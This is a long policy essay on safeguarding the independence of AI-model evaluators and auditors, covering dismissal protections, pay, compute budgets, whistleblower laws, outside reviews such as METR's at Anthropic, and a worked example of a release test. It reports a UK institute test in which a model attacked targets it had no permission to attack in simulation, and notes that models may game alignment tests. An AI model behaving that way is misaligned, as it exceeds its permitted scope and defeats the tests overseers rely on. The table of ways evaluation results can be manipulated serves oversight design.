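Figures from Boeing give a better idea than a few dismissals can of how common fear is among people who judge their employer's product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, lets some Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA when they decide whether a design meets the rules.

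The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined this arrangement in its 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey of the certifiers, in which 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

The survey measured what people perceived, so it can't show how often pressure changed a decision. But these employees had a formal duty to a regulator, which evaluators at an AI company don't have. If more than a quarter of them were afraid to report pressure, an AI company should not assume that its evaluators feel safe just because few have complained.

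In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in who could serve as a certifier, made it illegal for Boeing's supervisors to interfere with certifiers' work, and required a review by an expert panel. Boeing also reorganised the unit. The panel reported in February 2024 that the reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and through the ranking that determines who is furloughed, or temporarily laid off, first. Certifiers and other employees also doubted that they could use Boeing's reporting systems without suffering for it.

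Boeing changed who supervised the certifiers but did not fully protect their pay and job security. An AI company could easily make the same mistake if its evaluators reported to a new safety executive while their old managers still influenced raises and redundancies.

### Who can remove an evaluator

The simplest protection is to require a board committee's consent before the company can appoint or dismiss the head of evaluation or anyone who signs findings. Companies already do something similar for internal auditors, whose professional standards call for the board to approve the chief auditor's appointment and removal. Before agreeing to a dismissal, the committee should see the charge in writing and hear from the evaluator without the chief executive present.

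A company can remove an evaluator without a dismissal by transferring them, giving their work to another team, or abolishing the post. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of its preparedness team in July 2024 without a public announcement, and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the role too. Neither change proves that anyone had objected to a finding. But the company should also need the committee's consent for transfers, team mergers and changes in reporting lines, and it should announce a new head of evaluation within days.

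The committee must also be able to withstand pressure from the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Directors who remember this may hesitate to defend an evaluator. Anthropic could give the committee's role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no company has tested such an arrangement in a serious dispute.

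Fixed terms help protect evaluators, but the quietest way to remove someone is to let their term run out. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so they are never more than a year from reappointment. A single four-year term, which the company could end early only for stated misconduct or incompetence, would be better. However, an evaluator in the last year may start looking for a good job elsewhere in the company. A guaranteed return to an equivalent research post would reduce this problem, though not for someone who hoped for a promotion.

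Four years is a guess, and only the few people who sign findings need such terms. For junior evaluators, it would be enough for the committee to review any dismissal that happens within a year of an adverse finding.

### Pay and shares

An obvious rule is that an evaluator's bonus must not depend on a launch date or a revenue target, but this doesn't cover shares, which can matter far more. An evaluator with $2 million of company stock would lose $100,000 if news of a delay cut the price by 5%, which gives them a reason to avoid a delay even without pressure from a manager.

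The company could pay signers in cash, or have a trustee sell their shares on a schedule fixed in advance. But shares have made many AI researchers rich, so a company that pays only in cash will struggle to recruit good evaluators. A sensible compromise would be to match the total pay of researchers at the same level but keep most of it out of the company's stock. The board committee would set the pay by formula, since Boeing's experience shows that an ordinary salary review can put pressure on evaluators.

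Managers could still reward agreeable evaluators with promotions and better projects. The committee can check for this each year by comparing what happened to evaluators who signed adverse findings with what happened to those who didn't. With only five or ten evaluators, the comparison would prove little, but a run of bad outcomes after adverse findings would justify questions.

The fear of losing shares can also keep people quiet after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it threaten to cancel former employees' vested shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it. Contracts should state that evaluators keep what they have earned, regardless of how they leave or what they lawfully say.

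### Computing power and time

A team can keep all its members and still lack the resources to do its job. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests. The team broke up that month, after both its leaders resigned.

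Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised computing power would have become a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew, because the promise was based on what the company had in July 2023. A 20% share would have fallen to 5% once the company had four times as much computing power.

Evaluators need a guaranteed computing budget that grows with the models. For each model, the company could reserve computing power for evaluation equal to a percentage of what it used in training, along with a fixed testing period. The percentage should be based on what earlier evaluations used, plus a margin for tests that go wrong, as when OpenAI's experts had to repeat Astra's attack on a web browser.

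Managers could still deliver the computing power at an inconvenient time, or refuse to hire anyone to use it. The evaluators should state in each finding what they were promised and what they received. They could then cite a shortage as a reason to report "not ruled out". Evaluators could also ask for more computing power than they need, since any team can find a use for more, so the committee should adjust the reserve once a year.

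### A line to the board

Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. The executives' answer was that testing had to be quick to keep launches on schedule. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from them in August.

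A direct line to the board is meant for such cases. It works best when the head of evaluation routinely meets the committee alone, every quarter and after every adverse finding. If evaluators had to request a meeting, the request would look like an accusation, and many would put off asking.

A direct line to the board doesn't protect the people who use it unless the company promises that protection in writing. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he had received a warning after sharing a security memo with board members, and that OpenAI later cited the memo when it dismissed him. OpenAI said that raising those concerns had not led to his dismissal. Balesni also lost his job despite his contacts with directors. Directors also need enough technical help to understand what they hear, because an executive can usually make a worrying result sound routine to someone who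 deals with the subject four times a year.

### A written right to speak

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that they offered few details. That is a fair complaint, but people bound by such agreements can be expected to offer few details.

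Korbak needed written rules on which people at METR he could talk to, what he could tell them without asking, and who would decide doubtful cases. A general promise of openness wouldn't have settled the dispute over him. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would also have helped OpenAI, which could have cited the limit it said they had overstepped.

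The right should cover test results, testing conditions, disagreements about a finding, and any pressure the evaluator has faced. It need not cover model weights or training method details unless the outside evaluator's contract allows for them. Staff should use a channel that keeps a record of all messages. They would speak less frankly if managers could read that record at will, so the board committee should hold it and open it only in response to a specific complaint.

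A company could evade these protections by labelling everything confidential or by taking weeks to approve each disclosure. It would help to let the evaluator go ahead if nobody had raised a specific objection within two working days. The company should not be able to require approval for reports to a regulator.

### What the law protects in late 2026

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't one the law forbids. Some laws forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, but each protects only certain people who report certain subjects to certain recipients.

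| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague able to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company's own channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
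| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud on shareholders or breaches of securities rules | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees and contractors, including former ones | AI-related breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to serious dangers | A supervisor, federal officials or Congress |

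SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest fit for evaluators. It forbids companies from retaliating against covered employees for making these reports, or using contracts to prevent them from doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter.

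SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who thinks a week of testing was too short may have no specific danger to report. They could still report the company for breaking its published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. But a vague framework is hard to break, so when Anthropic filed a thinner document as its SB 53 framework, it also left its evaluators with less to report. The law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful to an evaluator whose finding management has softened in public. SB 53 does not protect contractors, although companies use them for some of their testing.

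In Europe, the Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers many more people than SB 53 and makes employers justify any harm they did to someone who reported a breach. But it doesn't cover dangers that involve no breach of the rules, and a researcher working in San Francisco for an American company would probably struggle to rely on it. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice have also promised not to retaliate against people who tell the authorities about serious risks from their models.

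Anthropic's staff gained the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when the company went public in November. An evaluator there who believed a securities filing misstated a finding could report it to a supervisor or the Securities and Exchange Commission. An evaluator who thought an accurately described model was too dangerous to release would have no claim under the act.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would fill the largest gap in federal law by protecting people who report serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. In an October 2026 letter, House Democrats asked Altman to promise voluntarily not to dismiss whistleblowers. They would have less need to ask for this if such a law were in force.

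None of these measures lists a private evaluator such as METR among the recipients employees may report to. Korbak's work probably made him a covered employee under SB 53, but the law wouldn't have protected a conversation with METR unless he had also raised the same concern with a listed recipient. Until legislators change this, evaluators' right to speak to outside testers depends on their contracts.

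### Leaks, poor work and isolation

Companies have good reasons to resist some of these protections. A leaked model design can help a careless rival or a hostile government, and so cause the harm that evaluators are there to prevent. OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals there followed the arrest of an engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A safety researcher who passes secrets to a friend has broken a duty, even if the friend also works on safety.

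Evaluators who keep missing dangerous capabilities should be dismissed, and so should those who keep raising alarms that a second team can't reproduce. If nobody could dismiss evaluators, they would be less accountable than the executives they are supposed to check.

These objections rule out permanent jobs, but they don't require letting the chief executive dismiss evaluators at will. A company that suspects a leak could cut off the evaluator's access within minutes and keep paying them while the board committee considers the evidence, with a decision due in perhaps ten working days. The committee would ask what the rule said, what the evaluator did, and how the company had treated others who did the same. If the company alleged poor work, the committee would look for criticisms that managers had recorded before the unwelcome finding, since complaints that begin the week afterwards deserve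 little weight. The company would pay two weeks' salary during the review and face some embarrassment if its accusation turned out to be wrong.

Isolation is a harder problem. Evaluators with their own budget, pay scale and route to the board may come to seem like outsiders. Engineers may stop telling them about new techniques, and executives may treat their findings as a formality. CBS's election analysts had a similar problem in 2000. A company can reduce this risk by lending engineers to the evaluation team for six months at a time, provided they take no part in findings on models they helped to build. It can also require executives to answer each adverse finding in writing. Executives could still answer without changing anything, but directors could read each answer alongside the finding.

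## Evaluators, auditors and laws from outside the company

A company can write strong protections for its evaluators and then ignore those protections, and the evaluators would find it hard to tell anyone. Someone outside the company has to be able to check both the evaluators' findings and the conditions they worked under. Five kinds of outsiders already do some of this checking or soon will.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls access | Who may publish | Who must act on the result |
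|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers invited before a release | The company, or the tester's own funders | The company | Depends on the contract | Nobody |
| Reviewers of a company's risk report | Usually the reviewer's own funders | The company | The reviewer, after the company removes confidential details | Nobody |
| Evaluators placed inside the company | Varies; METR takes no fee from Anthropic | The company, which can withdraw it | The evaluator, with the same limit | Nobody |
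| Auditors the company hires | The company | The company, under a contract | Depends on the contract | Nobody, unless a law or the contract says so |
| Public bodies | Taxpayers | The company in Britain, the law in the EU | The public body | Nobody in Britain; the company in the EU, if officials order it |

Only European officials can insist on testing a model. The other arrangements work for as long as the company cooperates.

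Invited testing is the weakest of these outside checks, because the company picks the tester, hands over the model and sets the launch date. It is still worth having, since a tester who complains in print about a short test, as the UK AI Security Institute did over Astra, creates a record that the company's own staff might not dare to create.

### Checking the company's argument

A risk report gives an outsider something more definite to examine than a model does, because it contains an argument and a conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) accepted this conclusion but rejected Anthropic's argument for it. METR had access to some non-public material for the review.

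Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

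Fox's Arizona call in 2020 had the same defect. It was correct, but the evidence didn't justify the confidence. A reviewer who could only pass or fail Anthropic's report would have had to pass it, and nobody would have heard about the survey. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections, and told readers to prefer the first. Otherwise a company could fix its mistakes before publication and leave no sign of them.

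Reviewers who see private material can also catch omissions from the public version. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company's August report for disclosing alarming things it did not have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." Ordinary readers have to presume this, but METR had the private version.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That number matters because of a threshold in the company's policy, which Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the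 private report, Anthropic was less sure that it was below that level. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

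METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, so it would be unfair to call it false. But it left out the doubt expressed in the private version, and only someone who had read both could tell. METR published its review on 5 November. Anthropic had said in a filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had met it. It cited only expectations about future models, so it did not concede METR's point, and nobody outside the company knows whether the review changed the wording.

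### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The review was part of a larger investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

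Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask for or get the chance to try the unreleased models, so it examined records and questioned people but ran no new tests.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks clear enough to grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or three times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

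A range that wide only weakly supports any exact number, but the access still changed what METR could conclude. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview. The unreleased models' scores make that argument very hard to defend. An evaluator who sees a model only just before launch will miss whatever the company is already using to build the next one.

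### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that METR could freely state its main conclusions but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

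Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and now its responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would hurt Anthropic commercially and help its rivals speed up.

That defence has merit, because an outside review that taught every competitor how to accelerate would defeat the purpose of a safety measure. But the secrecy that serves the public here also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and the company alone decided what to remove. As METR acknowledged, readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

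Such heavy redaction is avoidable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. METR publishes such a statement each time, so anyone can see that the November assessment was different.

Someone without a commercial stake should read the full report. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should want to see it and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A less hostile method would be to routinely give the full report to the board and a regulator, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for some audits. An expiry date on each redaction would also help. A training method that is a valuable secret in November may be common knowledge a year later, and METR could then publish the evidence.

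### Evaluators who can be sent home

On 15 October, while METR was still finishing that assessment, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require redactions.

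Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it. Accenture is large enough to be financially secure without Anthropic, but it may still not want to annoy Anthropic, because the two have a business partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's clients.

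Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab employees.

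Gyges is right about authority, and the comparison with banking fails there because a bank cannot order its supervisors to leave. Gyges's September point about independence is now weaker, because METR has since said publicly that Anthropic may have been over a threshold that the company said it was under. Friendship could still keep METR from thinking of some questions, and published criticism can't reveal which ones.

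A company could partly make up for the missing authority by promising to announce and explain, within days, any decision to end or narrow an evaluator's access. It should also announce when the evaluator's main contact leaves. An evaluator can lose the person who made its contract useful even while the contract continues, as happened when OpenAI dismissed the researcher who dealt with METR.

### A government's own test

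The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so taxpayers, not AI companies, fund it. It publishes under its own name, but it has no power to make a company hand over a model or delay a launch.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute tested whether the model, when told only to complete a hacking test, would attack targets it had no permission to attack. Another AI model simulated the whole setting, so nothing real was at risk, and the filters that normally block such behaviour were off. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked such targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The institute published the detailed account on 28 September, 25 days after the model went on sale.

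The institute's next test checked OpenAI's own rating more directly. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how staff built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, had its security design reviewed, and added no deliberate vulnerabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra broke in 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

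Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It cautions that the safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. A customer using the public version could not expect the same result.

The institute was a real second source because it built its own test and reached the same conclusion as OpenAI's experts. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a flaw specific to OpenAI's method. However, the confirmation came three months after OpenAI had given the model the highest rating it uses. The institute would do more good by testing models that a company has placed just below a threshold, because a mistaken or convenient finding there would let the company avoid safeguards.

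### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, would turn these scattered arrangements into a profession. They define an audit as a rigorous check, by a third party with secure access to non-public information, of whether a company's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. Auditors would look at misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models used only internally and how it makes safety decisions.

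Because audits differ in depth, each would carry one of four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 reflects the best current practice. The auditor relies a good deal on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the minimum for all advanced developers. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

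METR's work at Anthropic seems to have come close to level 2 in access, but only on one subject. It was far from level 4, because Anthropic could decline requests, including the most important ones.

The proposal includes several rules to protect auditors from pressure. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms, would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

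Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to having the company pay. There is good experimental evidence for this from pollution auditing. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a common pool and recheck some of their readings. Those auditors gave far fewer false passes than auditors whom the factories had chosen and paid, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. Who pays the auditor probably matters more for AI, because the danger from a model is much harder to measure than smoke, and an auditor who wants to please the client therefore has more room to do so without lying.

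Some contributors to the proposal work for bodies that might do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in it. Cotra, a critic of the proposal, also works at METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she worries that talk of auditing is premature. She argues that companies seldom make structured claims that anyone could verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it was trained to do well on that kind of test. She would rather have companies publish their evidence so that researchers can argue about it.

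Her objection is convincing when the question is whether a model is safe, and an audit certificate on that question could give false comfort. But an auditor can check whether the evaluators got their 20 working days, whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing a score, and whether the published finding matches the signed one. Answering those questions takes access, patience and ordinary record-keeping, all of which are available now.

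### Auditors first, standards afterwards

In the United States, the push for outside auditors has come from a voluntary agreement. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. A summary line in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force.

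On 3 December the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Reviews by the boards are also due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

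The companies have four weeks to choose auditors, who, oddly, will start work about a month before anyone has settled what they should audit against. A company could use that gap to write a narrow contract and later point out that the auditor had found nothing wrong. The accord is not binding, so a company that did this, or missed the deadline, would face embarrassment at most.

It is still progress, since a year earlier seven of the twelve companies that SaferAI scored had written nothing about internal audit. How much the new auditors achieve will depend on the contracts companies are signing this month. A good contract would let the auditor choose what to examine and publish its own summary. It would also require the auditor to report to the board, and the company to explain publicly if it ended the contract early.

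### Rules for everyone

A shared standard would solve a problem that no company can solve alone, since a careful company loses ground to a careless one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the industry in July 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed one. The American networks' promise to wait for the last polls to close is an encouraging precedent, because the networks kept it once all of them had made it. But that promise was easier to write and check than standards for dangerous capabilities would be. If the three companies drafted those standards, they would be deciding how strictly to regulate themselves, so the body would need outside members with votes to stop them from settling on whatever they already do.

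Amodei went further in his November essay and asked for legislation. His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He does not support a general pause, but he would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait might be the most useful part for evaluators, because it would give them testing time that no executive could shorten.

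Europe already has some binding rules. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, as well as doing their own tests. Exceptions apply if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. The second exception is sensible while so few evaluators exist, but a company could exploit it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. A company that uses this exception must at least allow for the extra uncertainty in its assessment.

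Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the AI Act that underlies it. The European Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers are only a few months old, so there is hardly any record of how officials use them.

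New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law doesn't require companies to hire an auditor. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which would mean little to a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The 72-hour reporting rule probably matters more than the fines, because officials can compare the reports with the company's public statements.

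### Capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The phrase usually means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it regulates. It covers two different complaints when applied to AI auditing.

One objection to mandatory audits is that large firms want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Suppose a full audit costs $5 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. This is a serious objection to a rule that applies to everyone, and a good reason for the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 to place their main duties on large developers. However, a small company exempt from those duties might one day release a dangerous model.

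The objection is weaker against Amodei's particular plan. A compulsory wait before using a much stronger model for research would mainly restrict companies that have such models, including Anthropic. A company can be right about a rule that benefits it, so it is more useful to ask which parts of a proposal would bind its author.

The other complaint is that outside evaluators and auditors gradually adopt the outlook of the people they check. They attend the same parties, hope for the same jobs and want the next contract. Gyges even says that presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. There's no good evidence of such a motive at Anthropic, which has let METR publish unwelcome conclusions, but an oversight scheme should work even for a company that has one. Cooling-off periods and payment from a common pool would help, as would a regulator who sometimes repeats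 an auditor's work without warning.

### One count, several calls

Election desks have already tried sharing the expensive part of their work. For the 2026 midterms, five networks were to use the AP's count while making their own calls. Evaluators could share test networks, reports of past incidents and recordings of what a model did during a test, then reach separate findings. This would be cheaper than each evaluator building everything itself, and disagreements would be easier to understand because the evaluators would be looking at the same evidence. Sharing does not force them to agree. In 2000 the AP declined to follow five networks in calling Florida for Bush.

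But all the networks relied on one supplier that night, the Voter News Service, and its errors misled five desks within minutes. Adding more desks would not have helped. Suppose there is a chance s that a flaw in a shared test hides a dangerous capability from everyone, and that otherwise each of n evaluators misses it with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them miss it is

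s + (1 − s)pⁿ.

If s and p are both 5%, a single evaluator misses the danger about 9.8% of the time, and two evaluators both miss it about 5.2% of the time. Ten evaluators would still all miss it about 5% of the time, because they would be using the same flawed test. A company that already has two evaluators would therefore gain much more from adding a second test than from adding a third evaluator.

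METR is already close to being a shared supplier. It has staff inside Anthropic and a place in OpenAI's pilot, and it has assessed Google and Meta. It also describes itself as a partner of the UK AI Security Institute and a technical adviser to the European AI Office. Nobody planned this, and METR holds the position largely because it is good at the work. But one blind spot in its methods could affect several companies and two public authorities. METR would also be the obvious target for anyone who wanted to weaken outside scrutiny, because a company that cut off its access or a funder that withdrew would damage the checks on everybody.

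For a model near a threshold, at least one finding should therefore come from an evaluator that designed its own tests and has different funding, as the institute did with Zero Energy. Evaluators should also publish which tests, data and staff they share with one another, so that nobody relies on a separate check that doesn't exist, as ABC did in 2000.

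## A release decision worked through, and how to audit it

In this invented example, a company has nearly finished training a model that writes software well, and its evaluation team has to find out whether the model could break into an ordinary business network by itself. The scores are also invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real test.

### Three hundred tasks in twenty days

Before the final training run ends, the team writes and dates a plan. The model will attempt 300 hacking tasks, with up to three hours for each, and the team will run 15 a day for 20 working days. The company's threshold is a success rate of 50%.

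*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats such tests as proxies for a threshold that may itself be fairly abstract. According to *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a threshold can be a test score, a count of flaws found from a known list, or a level of human skill, but experts who see the results should be able to agree on whether the model has passed it. A percentage makes that agreement easy, but 50% may still be the wrong place to draw the line.

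Any score is only an estimate of the model's true success rate, which is the share it would solve if the team had an endless supply of similar tasks. The plan therefore uses a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. The evaluators may rule out the dangerous capability only if the whole interval lies below 50%. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, the interval is roughly

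p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

On day 7 the team grades the hundredth task, and the model has solved 42. The interval is about 32% to 52%, so the team cannot yet rule the capability out. By day 20 the model has solved 126 of 300, which is still 42%, but the interval has narrowed to about 36% to 48% and now meets the rule. The evaluators sign and lock a finding that the model is below the threshold. An executive then decides to release the model, and records who will benefit and what monitoring the company will use.

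The extra 200 tasks helped the company as well as the public. A model whose true rate is 42% would pass this rule about 38% of the time with 100 tasks and 81% with 300.

The plan also has to name the formula for the confidence interval, because close results can depend on it. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) uses the Wilson interval for pass rates. If the model had solved 40 of 100 tasks, it would pass under the Wilson interval, whose upper end would be 49.8%, but fail under the more cautious exact binomial interval, whose upper end would be 50.3%.

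### How to get a different answer

Someone who wanted a different outcome could change the test or how people interpret the results. The table shows what would happen to the same model in each case.

| What happens | Tasks solved | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team follows the plan | 126 of 300 | 36–48% against 50% | Ruled out |
| Testing stops on day seven | 42 of 100 | 32–52% against 50% | Not ruled out |
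| Testing stops, and only the score counts | 42 of 100 | 42% against 50% | Ruled out |
| Testing stops, and the threshold rises | 42 of 100 | 32–52% against 55% | Ruled out |
| Testing stops, and an 80% interval replaces the 95% one | 42 of 100 | 36–48% against 50% | Ruled out |
| The model gets one hour per task instead of three | 102 of 300 | 29–39% against 50% | Ruled out |

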